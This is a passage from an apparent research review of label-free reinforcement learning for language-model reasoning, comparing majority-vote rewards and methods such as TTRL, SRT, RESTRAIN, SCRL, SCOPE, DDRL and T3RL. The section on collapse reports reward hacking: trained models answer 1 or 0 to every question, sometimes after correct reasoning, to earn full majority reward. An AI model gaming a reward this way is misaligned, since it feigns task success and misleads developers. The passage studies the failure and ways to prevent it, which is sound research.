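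Shared misconceptions should also break the agreement. If a model fails to convert minutes to hours on many questions, the wrong labels will reinforce the same mistake, and larger batches won't cancel it. Wilson and colleagues predict this but did not test it with real misconceptions. Wang, Wang and colleagues derived a bound for training on preference pairs that has the same implication, since its term for systematic label errors need not shrink as the number of pairs grows.

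### Training on 32 wrong majorities

In most batches, questions with correct labels can compensate for those with wrong ones. He et al. removed nearly all the correct labels by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority reward on 32 DAPO problems whose majority answers were wrong. The votes on these problems soon settled on wrong answers, but accuracy still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which were not used in training.

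He and colleagues suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on an ordinary set of 32 DAPO problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the divergence for a set of 512. This could explain why the model kept its existing abilities, but not why it got better at other problems.

Correct labels on other questions can't explain much of the gain either, because there were hardly any. Wrong labels may have taught the model something useful, such as finishing its work and stating a readable answer, since a sample needs a readable answer to receive a majority reward. Wilson and colleagues' measurements fit this idea: on questions with wrong majority answers, the gradients from majority rewards still shared a direction, with an average cosine of 0.009, compared with 0.007 for the gold gradients. Training the same model with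 a reward for any readable answer would show how much of the improvement came from learning to finish and state one.

He and colleagues saw a similar effect with an entropy-based reward. They trained the model separately on each of six problems where the highest-reward sample was usually wrong, and each time its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. But they had picked two test problems that the model also learned to answer correctly when trained on them directly, so these may have been unusually easy to correct.

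### Why some runs still damage individual problems

These gains seem to conflict with the per-problem results of Lin and colleagues, who found many more degraded problems than learned ones. But they tracked only the problems used for training. In He and colleagues' run, the model kept getting the training problems wrong while its accuracy on other problems rose, so both effects can occur together.

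That can't be the whole explanation, because Zuo and colleagues also measured gains on the problems they trained on. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority accuracy on MATH-500 rose enough that at least 94 of the 500 problems must have changed from a wrong majority answer to a right one.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on the model. Lin and colleagues found most of the damage in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and very little in Qwen3-4B. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast when true answers were replaced with each model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models trained on mathematics or science tolerated wrong labels on up to 70% of questions, while Llama's accuracy on new mathematics problems suffered at 50%. Llama's training reward was nearly the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorizing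 the wrong labels.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a model's earlier training prepared it for the subject. Qwen also did poorly with 50% wrong labels on graph problems, which are rare in ordinary training data. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest one way this could work. The gold gradients of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had less in common than those of the Qwen models, so it needed more questions per batch (about 66, compared with about 37 for Qwen3-4B-Base) for the shared direction to outweigh the differences between questions.

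Lin and colleagues used batches of only eight questions, and their settings list a mini-batch size of 1, so each update may have come from a single question. They also made 30 passes over MATH-500. Small batches and repeated passes both give a wrong label more chance to affect the model's answer to that question. The table compares the three experiments.

| Experiment | Questions per batch | Passes over the training questions | Effect on training questions | Effect on other questions |
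|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 256 | less than one | similar accuracy to the gold run for 15 steps | 13 of 66 wrong majorities corrected |
| He and colleagues, 32 problems | 32 | hundreds | no right majority after step 100 | accuracy rose |
| Lin and colleagues, MATH-500 | 8 | 30 | many more degraded than learned | not reported |

The definitions also make learning harder to detect than damage. Lin and colleagues don't count a problem as learned if its fraction of right samples rises from 30% to 90%. They classify it as having no significant change. Less than 1% of the MATH-500 problems fell into that category for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, so the test for learning missed few improvements there.

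Their starting figure may hide more corrections, because it already includes the earliest improvements. Wilson and colleagues observed their corrections within 20 steps. Their count of majority answers can also hide declines, because it doesn't change when a problem's fraction of correct samples falls from 90% to 60%.

There is still evidence of damage despite these differences, and the experiments don't show how much each difference contributes. A direct test would be to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately with batches of 8 and 256 questions and track the same measures on training problems and new ones.

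## Collapse to one answer across a whole training set

Training on one question changes a model's answers to other questions. This can correct mistakes, but it can also push the model towards the same wrong answer on many questions. After long training on a large set of questions, some models give the same answer to every question, which earns the highest possible majority reward.

### Why a constant answer earns full reward

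The majority reward compares a sample only with other samples for the same question. If a model answers 1 to every question, all its samples agree, so each gets a reward of 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal strategy under the majority reward and call it reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task.

Any model that always gives the same answer to the same question earns full reward, as these invented cases show. Giving one answer to every question is therefore only one of the optimal strategies.

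| Model | Majority reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer every time | 1 | 100% |
| Always repeats its first majority answer to each question, and 60% of these are right | 1 | 60% |
| Answers 1 to every question, which is right for 2% of them | 1 | 2% |

All of these models earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on which one training reaches first. Shafayat and colleagues expect the model to give the same answer to every question when that is easier to learn than solving the problems. Doing so also earns full reward on questions the model has never seen, unlike memorizing a separate answer for each question.

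A collapsed model has little chance of recovering. Its votes are unanimous, so the majority reward no longer produces any updates.

Collapse is possible because the labels change with the model. If the labels instead come from the original model and stay fixed, a model that answers 1 to every question earns a reward only on questions labelled 1. This helps explain why training on fixed labels was more stable in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments.

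### SRT's collapse on DAPO

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps of SRT on DAPO, then fell. As accuracy fell, the majority reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. Training with true answers kept improving the model beyond this point.

After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every question. Its entire response to a problem about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. Before this training, the model had started a sensible solution to the same problem. The text before the final answer had become almost random, so token entropy was high even though the answer never varied. Falling token entropy is therefore not a reliable warning of this kind of collapse.

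Accuracy peaked before the model saw any problem twice, so repeated votes on the same questions did not cause the decline. Each step used 16 questions, so 600 steps covered 9,600 of the 17,398 problems. What the model learned from one question must have carried over to the next.

The same model also collapsed on the easier MATH training set, but only after more than two passes over it.

### Correct reasoning followed by the answer 0

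Rahman and colleagues found a similar failure when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems with a majority reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. They include two of the model's samples from step 846, after the collapse.

One problem asks how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration. The model correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. The other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against friction. The model derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both samples got a reward of 1 because all the other samples for those problems also gave 0 as the final answer.

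Unlike the SRT model, this model could still solve the problems. The majority reward depends only on the final answer, so the model lost no reward by ignoring its own reasoning. Two samples are too few to show how often the reasoning was still right, but Rahman and colleagues report that the model answered 0 regardless of the problem.

### Five rewards that need no answer key

He and colleagues tested whether better settings or a different reward could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards computed without the true answers.

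| Reward | What it favours | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority reward | Agreement with the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | Next-token predictions with low entropy | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Tokens with a high average log-probability | Repetitive text |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |

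The last three failures follow from the formulas. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so short responses score higher. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.00003. The two entropy rewards average over tokens instead. Repeated text is easy to predict, so adding more of it improves the average.

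On three benchmarks, the model trained with the majority reward at first matched or exceeded the accuracy of one trained with true answers. Later, the majority reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark accuracy fell.

He and colleagues then varied four settings for each reward. The table shows the results for the majority reward.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 and 0.8 soon became unstable; 1.2 stayed stable longest but had a lower peak than 1.0 |
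| Questions per parameter update | Collapse within 20 steps with 1; most stable with 64 |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | Delayed collapse by about 40 steps |
| Samples per question | Collapse within 180 steps with 32 and within 220 with 16; stable for a full pass (about 270 steps) with 8 or fewer |

The early collapse with one question per update looks worse than it is, because each step covered 64 questions and therefore included 64 updates, or about 1,280 in 20 steps. He and colleagues attribute the collapse to outdated rewards, since the model changes between the vote and the later updates. The larger number of updates probably contributed too.

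Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data. He et al. conclude that collapse is probably a fundamental limit of such rewards and that better settings only postpone it.

Self-certainty is a partial exception. The number of samples and the number of questions per update hardly affected it, and it did not collapse when training included the penalty for moving away from the original model. But it improved the model less. Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty collapsed in every setting they tried, so its stability may depend on the model or the data.

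### Why some models last longer

He and colleagues also trained several other models on DAPO with the majority reward. The fine-tuned models took longer to collapse than the base models in the comparison.

| Model | Earlier training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base model | Collapsed by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Fine-tuned on example responses | Improved at first, then collapsed |
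| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Base model | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fine-tuned on another model's reasoning | Reward accuracy stayed above 80% |

In two model families, the smaller model stayed stable for longer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and the 3-billion-parameter version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematics training, outlasted the 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps. He and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the reward, but they did not test this explanation.

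Rahman and colleagues found that extra training before reinforcement learning can help. Llama-3.2-3B improved under a majority reward after they fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics questions. It improved more if they had first trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on final solutions to the same questions, without the reasoning, did not help substantially. Selecting the worked reasoning required an answer key, because they kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer.

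### Time to collapse as a measure of a base model

He et al. propose choosing models for ordinary reinforcement learning by how long they take to collapse when trained with a majority reward. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the first step of this training at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. In tests on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, models that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 when trained with true answers. The Model Collapse Step was more strongly related to these gains than a measure based on the gap between pass@256 and pass@1.

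With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven with true answers. Seven models are too few to show how well the measure would work for other models.

He and colleagues say that the measure needs no true answers, but reward accuracy can't be computed without them. A developer without an answer key would need a substitute, such as the step at which the majority reward peaks. He and colleagues did not test any substitute.

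### Small training sets stay stable

The number of training problems strongly affects whether a model collapses. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step.

| Problems in the training set | Average passes over each problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapsed |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapsed |
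| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapsed |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapsed |

Repeat runs used 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds. The 32-problem runs never collapsed, and the 512-problem runs always did. The 32-problem runs repeated their problems most often, so repetition can't be the cause of the collapse.

Test-time training usually involves few problems, which may explain why it seldom collapses. In a separate comparison, the same model stayed stable on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and improved on AIME 2024, but collapsed when trained on all of DAPO.

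Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small training set, the votes become unanimous and the updates stop before the model learns to give every problem the same answer. On a large set, the model keeps encountering new problems with split votes, and each one again rewards it for making its answers agree.

The limit between 128 and 512 problems applies to one model and one dataset. TTRL, for example, worked well with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 500 problems of MATH-500.

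### How shared parameters can cause collapse

The theorem by He et al. about single questions can't explain a fall in accuracy to almost zero. If every question kept its first majority answer, accuracy would settle at the original model's majority-vote accuracy, which is usually higher than its single-response accuracy. Accuracy can collapse only if majority answers change from right to wrong.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this collapse to the parameters that questions share. (The Ding study of GPT-4.1's votes discussed earlier is a separate paper.) The theory starts with N questions, each with two possible answers, + and −. Each question has a score z, the log odds of +. Part of the score belongs to that question alone, and part comes from a parameter that raises or lowers all the scores together. In a language model, the shared part could be a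 habit of ending with a particular number.

With three samples per vote, the average push on a question's score is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of +. The push is positive if + is the more likely answer and negative if − is. The score of question i then changes at the rate

(η/N) · F_i + η · λ² · (average of F over all questions)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the coupling strength, which is how strongly the shared parameter affects each score. The first term is divided by N because each question supplies only 1/N of the training data. The second term is not divided by N because every question contributes to the shared parameter.

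Suppose half the questions favour + and half favour −, all equally strongly, so their pushes on the shared parameter cancel. Now suppose chance moves every score 0.1 towards +. The table shows the average push from each half after this shift.

| Original probability of the favoured answer | Push towards + | Push towards − | Effect on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.067 | 0.047 | It grows |
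| 0.88 | 0.076 | 0.084 | It shrinks |

When the model is uncertain, the questions that favour + now affect the scores more than the others do, so all the scores move further towards +. The other questions have the larger effect once the model is confident, which happens at a probability of about 0.79, and the shift then fades.

Each question becomes more confident in its own answer during training, and the shared shift stops growing once most questions have passed the boundary. Collapse therefore occurs if the shift first grows large enough to overturn the answers of the questions that favour −. Adding more questions gives each one a smaller share of the training, which slows its gain in confidence but not the growth of the shift. Large training sets therefore give the shift more time to grow.

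The number of questions needed for collapse is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the coupling strength, so doubling the coupling reduces the number to about a quarter. A model that starts out less certain collapses after fewer questions. The size of the initial chance shift matters much less, because the number depends only on the logarithm of that shift.

Ding's simulations followed this pattern. An eightfold increase in the coupling reduced the critical number of questions from 5,750 to 60. In runs that collapsed, the majority reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the same as guessing. When every question started above the boundary, no question's answer changed, even after ten times the usual training.

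According to the theory, training on one question can also make the model more confident in its existing answers to other questions, whatever those answers are. If this effect is strong enough, the model won't collapse to one answer, however many questions it trains on.

These predictions fit several results from language models. Base models with higher token entropy collapsed sooner, and SRT stayed stable on the easiest third of DAPO, where the votes were mostly decisive.

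### A test with a small Transformer

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. After training it briefly with true answers, Ding continued the training with a majority reward.

In one version, Ding took the network's output for the six digits and subtracted its output for the same digits with the two halves swapped. This cancels any change that pushes all outputs equally in one direction. Ding could restore a common push by adding a shared bias of a chosen strength. A run counted as collapsed if the network gave the same answer to more than three quarters of its training problems.

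| Network | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 190 of 252 |
| Common push removed | 0 of 168 |
| Weak shared bias added back | 132 of 168 |
| Strong shared bias added back | 335 of 336 |

This is good evidence that a shared direction causes collapse in this network. Removing that direction also builds in the useful fact that swapping the halves reverses the answer. But that fact alone did not prevent collapse, which returned with the shared bias.

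Whether runs collapsed also depended on the number of training problems. With one ordinary network, none of six runs collapsed on 16 problems, and all six collapsed on 512 or more.

The theory was less successful at predicting individual outcomes. In 71% of cases, forecasts based on measurements of the initial network were right about whether most runs would collapse, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The forecasts ranked the risk of collapse well but were usually too optimistic. In one ordinary network that started out too confident for the theory to predict collapse, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. The errors arise partly because training changes how strongly questions affect each other, which the theory treats as fixed.

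Ding also tried a bonus for using both answers equally often across a batch. Without it, seven of eight runs collapsed to one answer. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 runs collapsed, but accuracy still fell to about 50%. The network had learned an arbitrary rule that produced both answers about equally often.

Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the coupling in Qwen or Llama is unknown and the theory can't yet explain why the limit in He and colleagues' experiment lay between 128 and 512 problems. The effect of the number of samples also needs a direct test. In Ding's simulations with GRPO, going from 3 to 16 samples per question raised the critical number of questions from 548 to 1,557, which suggests that more samples protect against collapse. In He and colleagues' runs, collapse came sooner with more samples. Both could be true, because Ding's result concerns the number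 of questions needed for collapse, while He and colleagues' result concerns the number of training steps.

### Why cancelling errors do not prevent collapse

A push towards the same answer on every question does not cancel in a large batch, so these results are compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors from different questions mostly cancel.

Such a push can be too small to notice early in training. Suppose it starts at 0.1% of the size needed to overturn answers and grows by 1% per step. It is still at about 0.1% after 20 steps, but it reaches 39% after 600 steps and passes 100% before step 700. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted 26 steps, whereas SRT's accuracy on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 steps.

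Larger batches reduce the random variation that starts the push, but Ding's theory implies they have little effect on whether the model collapses. In the simulations, a 16-fold increase in batch size only about doubled the critical number of questions, from 355 to 765. Batch size is also different from training-set size. He and colleagues used 32 problems per step in all their subset runs, including those that collapsed.

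This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because nobody has measured the errors in a language model's updates from the start of a run until the model collapses. Such measurements should show the errors becoming more alike before accuracy falls.

### Stopping before the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training near peak accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and tracked accuracy on them using the true answers. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping when held-out accuracy was highest gave close to the best result on those sets too.

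Stopping early requires some labelled data, though much less than training with true answers. It also can't raise the model's peak performance, which on DAPO was well below what training with true answers reached.

A developer without labels can watch for a sudden jump in the majority reward or in the KL divergence. In SRT's run, these jumps coincided with the fall in accuracy, so the developer would need to return to an earlier saved version of the model. A high majority reward alone does not indicate collapse, because it was also high in SRT's stable run on easy problems. A more direct check is to count how often the same final answer appears across different questions. This would detect a model that answers 0 or 1 to everything, but would miss one that had settled on an arbitrary rule that produces varied answers, as Ding's network did.

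## Methods that learn from split votes

Stopping training early limits the damage from wrong labels but does not improve the labels. EVOL-RL rewards varied reasoning, TTRL-Guard gives strong minority answers a small reward, and R-Zero looks for questions with vote shares near one half, but all three treat the most frequent answer as the main target. Other methods change the target by sharing credit among several answers, ruling some answers out, or looking for evidence besides vote counts.

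### Spreading credit over several answers

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, made three changes to TTRL:

1. **Every answer is a candidate label.** For each distinct answer, the method computes the GRPO loss as if that answer were correct. It then adds up the losses, giving more weight to answers with more votes.
2. **A penalty for scattered votes.** If no answer has at least three of the 16 votes, the method assumes that every sample is wrong and gives each one an advantage of −1.
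3. **A fixed weight for each question.** Questions on which the original model's vote was split count for less throughout training.

The weight of answer j in the first change is

w_j = g(f_j) / (sum of g(f) over all the answers)

Here f_j is the answer's vote share and g is a bell-shaped function with width σ. A narrow bell puts nearly all the weight on the majority answer, and a very wide one weights all answers equally. The third change sets the question weight by applying the same function to the original model's vote share.

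The penalty applies only when the votes for a question are scattered, so on average it makes scattered votes less likely, even though it treats all the samples for that question alike. In that respect it rewards agreement, as TTRL does.

Yu, Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 DAPO problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | No training | TTRL | RESTRAIN | True answers |
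|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.0 | 76.3 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 17.9 | 20.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.4 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| Minerva | 26.0 | 35.9 | 36.5 | 40.1 |
| MMLU-STEM | 58.3 | 59.4 | 80.9 | 73.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.2 | 33.6 | 40.2 | 38.7 |
| Average | 38.0 | 42.2 | 51.0 | 51.4 |

On average, RESTRAIN comes within half a point of training with true answers, but only because it does better on the two science tests. It trails by 2.9 points on the four mathematics benchmarks. Its lead on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, may partly reflect better-formatted answers. Before training, OctoThinker 8B, the other model in the experiment, scored only 8.6% on MMLU-STEM. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its answers must have been missing or unreadable. OctoThinker's average over the six benchmarks was 30.6%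 with TTRL, 35.8% with RESTRAIN and 39.6% with true answers.

The baselines also did worse here than in earlier work. TTRL collapsed after about 50 steps. Training on the easiest problems, which had matched training with true answers in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, averaged 42.8%. The models and training length differed, so part of RESTRAIN's lead may come from a setup in which the older methods work poorly.

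RESTRAIN is also very sensitive to its settings:

| Setting | Lower value | Chosen value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the bell, σ | 42.2 (σ = 0.25) | 51.0 (σ = 0.5) | 37.0 (σ = 1) |
| Size of the penalty | 44.0 (0.1) | 51.0 (1) | 39.1 (2) |
| Votes needed to avoid the penalty | 42.5 (2) | 51.0 (3) | 43.0 (5) |

Each neighbouring value lowers the score by at least seven points and removes most or all of the advantage over TTRL. A developer without an answer key would have no direct way to find the narrow range that works. The question weights matter less, since removing them lowers the average to 47.7%. They have to stay fixed, though, because the model collapsed after about 100 steps when Yu, Su and colleagues recomputed them during training.

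In a test-time experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RESTRAIN averaged 41.4% on three benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for TTRL. The RESTRAIN score comes from greedy decoding, but the TTRL scores match those that Zuo and colleagues averaged over 16 samples, so the two are not strictly comparable.

EMPO also credits several answers. It groups the samples by meaning and rewards each one with its group's share of the samples, according to the formula in He and colleagues' overview of such rewards. If five of eight samples express the same idea in different words, each of those five gets a reward of 5/8. Because a program does not have to match the answers exactly, the method can also handle free text. However, it depends on how well the grouping works, and two explanations that differ only in a "not" may look similar but contradict each other.

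A soft vote still favours the largest group. The average reward in EMPO is the sum of the squared group shares, which is highest when all the answers fall in one group. If each group's probability could change independently of the wording, the average update would always widen the gap between the largest group and every other group. He et al. count EMPO among the methods whose rewards come only from the model's own outputs, and argue that all such methods sharpen the model's initial preferences.

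### Ruling out rare answers

Recognizing a wrong answer is often easier than identifying the right one. SCRL, the method from *What If Consensus Lies?*, uses this when votes are split. It reinforces the majority answer only if that answer has a vote share of at least 0.375 and leads the runner-up by more than 0.125. Otherwise, it can give only negative labels.

An answer gets a negative label if its vote share is below 0.125 and the samples that reached it had an average token entropy at least as high as the average for the question. The entropy condition keeps rare answers from being labeled negative if the model reached them with confidence. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-3B's correct samples had an average token entropy of 0.208, and its incorrect samples 0.288. Removing the entropy condition lowered accuracy after training from 8.4% to 3.6% on AIME 2025 and from 41.5% to 39.3% on AMC.

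The reward for a sample with answer a is

R = [vote share, if a is the positive label] + [vote share − 0.125, if a has a negative label] − 0.1 × (average entropy for a − average entropy for the question)

The table compares average accuracy over five benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Samples per vote | TTRL | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64 | 34.6 | 35.3 |
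| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32 | 41.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64 | 41.4 | 49.3 |

Most of the large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from Minerva, where TTRL broke down during training. On the other four benchmarks, SCRL's average lead is 2.8 points with 32 samples and 1.9 points with 64. With Qwen3-4B in its long-reasoning mode, SCRL led TTRL on AIME 2025 by 2.7 points with a response limit of 10,240 tokens and by 0.9 points with a limit of 15,360.

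SCRL also preserved more variety than TTRL. After SCRL training on AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-3B solved 60.2% of AMC problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 54.2% after TTRL and 67.5% before training.

In a run on AMC, the negative labels were almost always correct, which is to be expected because most rare answers are wrong. Ruling out a rare answer also does not show which of the leading answers is right. If a wrong answer wins by a wide margin, SCRL reinforces it just as TTRL does.

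### One vote under four rules

Suppose eight samples give answer A four times, B three times and C once, and all eight enter the update. The table shows each sample's advantage under four rules, using GRPO's scaling. For SCRL, it shows the case where C gets a negative label and the entropy term has no effect.

| Answer | TTRL | EMPO | RESTRAIN | SCRL, with C ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (four votes) | +1.00 | +0.77 | +0.13 | +0.38 |
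| B (three votes) | −1.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 | +0.38 |
| C (one vote) | −1.00 | −2.32 | −0.30 | −2.65 |

TTRL penalizes B as heavily as C, although B lost by a single vote. EMPO and RESTRAIN penalize B only slightly. SCRL favours A and B equally and penalizes only C.

The RESTRAIN column assumes that g peaks at a vote share of 1, so an answer with more votes always gets more weight. A, B and C then have weights of 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17. A sample that gave B has an advantage of −1 if the label is A, +1.29 if it is B and −0.38 if it is C. The weighted sum of these advantages is −0.08.

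RESTRAIN's numbers are small because the three losses largely cancel. As a result, split votes have less influence than one-sided votes, the reverse of TTRL. In TTRL, the average size of the advantages is 1.00 for this split vote and 0.66 for a seven-to-one vote. In RESTRAIN, the averages are 0.13 and 0.42, and the question weight usually widens the gap. So although RESTRAIN considers every answer, it learns much less from a split vote than TTRL does.

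With SCRL's published settings, this vote would give no labels. A's lead and C's share are both exactly 0.125, but the rules require a lead above 0.125 and a share below it. The SCRL column therefore needs a slightly higher threshold for rare answers.

Without labels, only the entropy term remains, and GRPO magnifies it. Suppose the average token entropies are 0.28 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.30 for C. The rewards are then −0.002, +0.004 and −0.004. GRPO divides these by their small standard deviation, which gives advantages of −0.63, +1.26 and −1.26. The division also cancels the factor of 0.1 that should keep the entropy term small. The update now favours B because the model was most certain while writing those samples.

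None of these rules can be best in every case. If B is right, TTRL does the most harm and SCRL helps. If A is right, TTRL reinforces it most clearly, while SCRL reinforces both A and a wrong answer.

### Several local votes and more confident reasoning

Weiqin Wang, Yile Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced SCOPE, which takes the model's confidence into account and can give different labels to different samples for the same question. (Their paper is also called *Beyond Majority Voting*, like the one by Wu, Tan and colleagues, but the methods are unrelated.)

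SCOPE splits each response into steps at the blank lines. It measures confidence at each token from the probabilities of the most likely candidates, and confidence is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability. SCOPE averages these values within each step and then across the steps, so a long step counts no more than a short one. It then weights each response's vote in proportion to this average. In the 4-3-1 vote, B would beat A only if B's responses were on average more than a third more confident than A's.

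SCOPE then divides the samples into subgroups. To choose each subgroup's label, it draws samples at random from the whole pool, with replacement, and takes a confidence-weighted vote among them. If each draw takes eight samples from the 4-3-1 pool and all are equally confident, B wins about a third of the time. Some of the samples that gave B would then earn a reward instead of a penalty. SCOPE chooses the subgroup size by balancing how many samples match their label against how many different labels the subgroups produce.

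Across AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, SCOPE improved on TTRL's average with all four models.

| Model | No training | TTRL | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.5 | 37.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.9 | 41.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.7 | 26.4 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6 | 58.2 | 62.2 |

The gains were not uniform. Llama lost 1.3 points on MATH-500, and with Qwen3-8B, EVOL-RL slightly outperformed SCOPE on that benchmark. SCOPE also needs about 10% more computation than TTRL.

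Tests with one part removed suggest that SCOPE improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more by not committing every sample to the same answer than by producing better labels. Confidence weighting in a single group raised label accuracy from 25.4% to 29.6%, close to the full method's 30.7%, but the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was only 16.7%, almost the same as TTRL's 16.5%. Subgroups without confidence weighting reached 20.4%, and the two together reached 22.5%. With Qwen3-8B, neither part helped much alone, but together they added 5.6 points.

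Confidence is a weak guide when a model is confidently wrong, and Jin and colleagues' results suggest that training makes it less informative.

### Removing misleading signals

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the votes that mislead training most. They drew 64 samples per question on MATH-500 and found that very frequent answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between were hard to judge. On 933 AIME problems, answers with at most five votes or at least 45 were also relatively easy to judge.

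DDRL trains on some of the samples that gave the majority answer and on those with the rarest answers, skipping most of the ones in between. At most half of the selected samples can come from the majority. It then replaces GRPO's scaled advantages with fixed values of +1 for the majority answer and −1 for any other, which prevents a majority with very few votes from getting an unusually large advantage. After reinforcement learning, DDRL draws 128 new samples per question and fine-tunes the model on some of those that agree with the majority.

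If DDRL selects four samples from the 4-3-1 vote, two will come from A, one from B and one from C. The total advantage for B is then −1, compared with −3 when TTRL uses all eight samples in the update.

The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 as Yu, He and colleagues added each part.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 45.9 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
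| With selected samples | 46.1 | 40.0 | 38.7 |
| With fixed advantages as well | 47.0 | 41.5 | 39.7 |
| With final fine-tuning as well | 52.9 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 5.9 of the 7.0 points come from the final fine-tuning. This stage is close to Huang and colleagues' 2022 method, but applied to a model whose answers to the same problem already agree more often. It took three to five minutes, while up to 72 minutes of further reinforcement learning brought little or no improvement. The evaluation covers only single responses, so it does not show how much variety the model lost in fine-tuning.

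Skipping the samples in between may add little to this model's accuracy. In a separate test, fixed advantages alone raised its accuracy to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and 75.0% on MATH-500, compared with 20.2% and 74.6% when combined with sample selection.

DDRL helped less with a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's average score rose from 63.9% to 65.3%, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 40.2% to 40.3%. DDRL still takes its positive label from the majority, so it can slow the growth of a popular wrong answer but can't identify it as wrong.

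### Running code to check the answers

A program can provide evidence that the votes lack. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use this evidence in a method called T3RL. A second language model reads each sample and translates its calculations into a short Python program. In their best-performing setting, a sample gets five votes if the program's output matches its answer, and one vote otherwise. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and training continues as in TTRL.

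Suppose that only one sample in the 4-3-1 vote passes the check, and its answer is B. B then has seven votes, A has four and C has one, so the label changes from A to B.

T3RL scored higher than TTRL for each of five models on each of three mathematics benchmarks, with average gains of 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. The largest relative gain was 31.6%, from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, or about one and a half more problems out of 30. The check changed the label on 5.4% of AIME 2024 problems, 10.8% of AMC problems and 12.9% of MATH-500 problems.

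Liao and colleagues also ran a version in which the model being trained wrote the programs, because a separate checking model could pass on its own knowledge. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 in percent.

| Who writes the checks | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (TTRL) | 15.8 | 13.3 | 36.4 |
| The model being trained | 16.7 | 16.9 | 39.8 |
| A separate 1.5-billion-parameter coding model | 20.8 | 17.1 | 40.0 |

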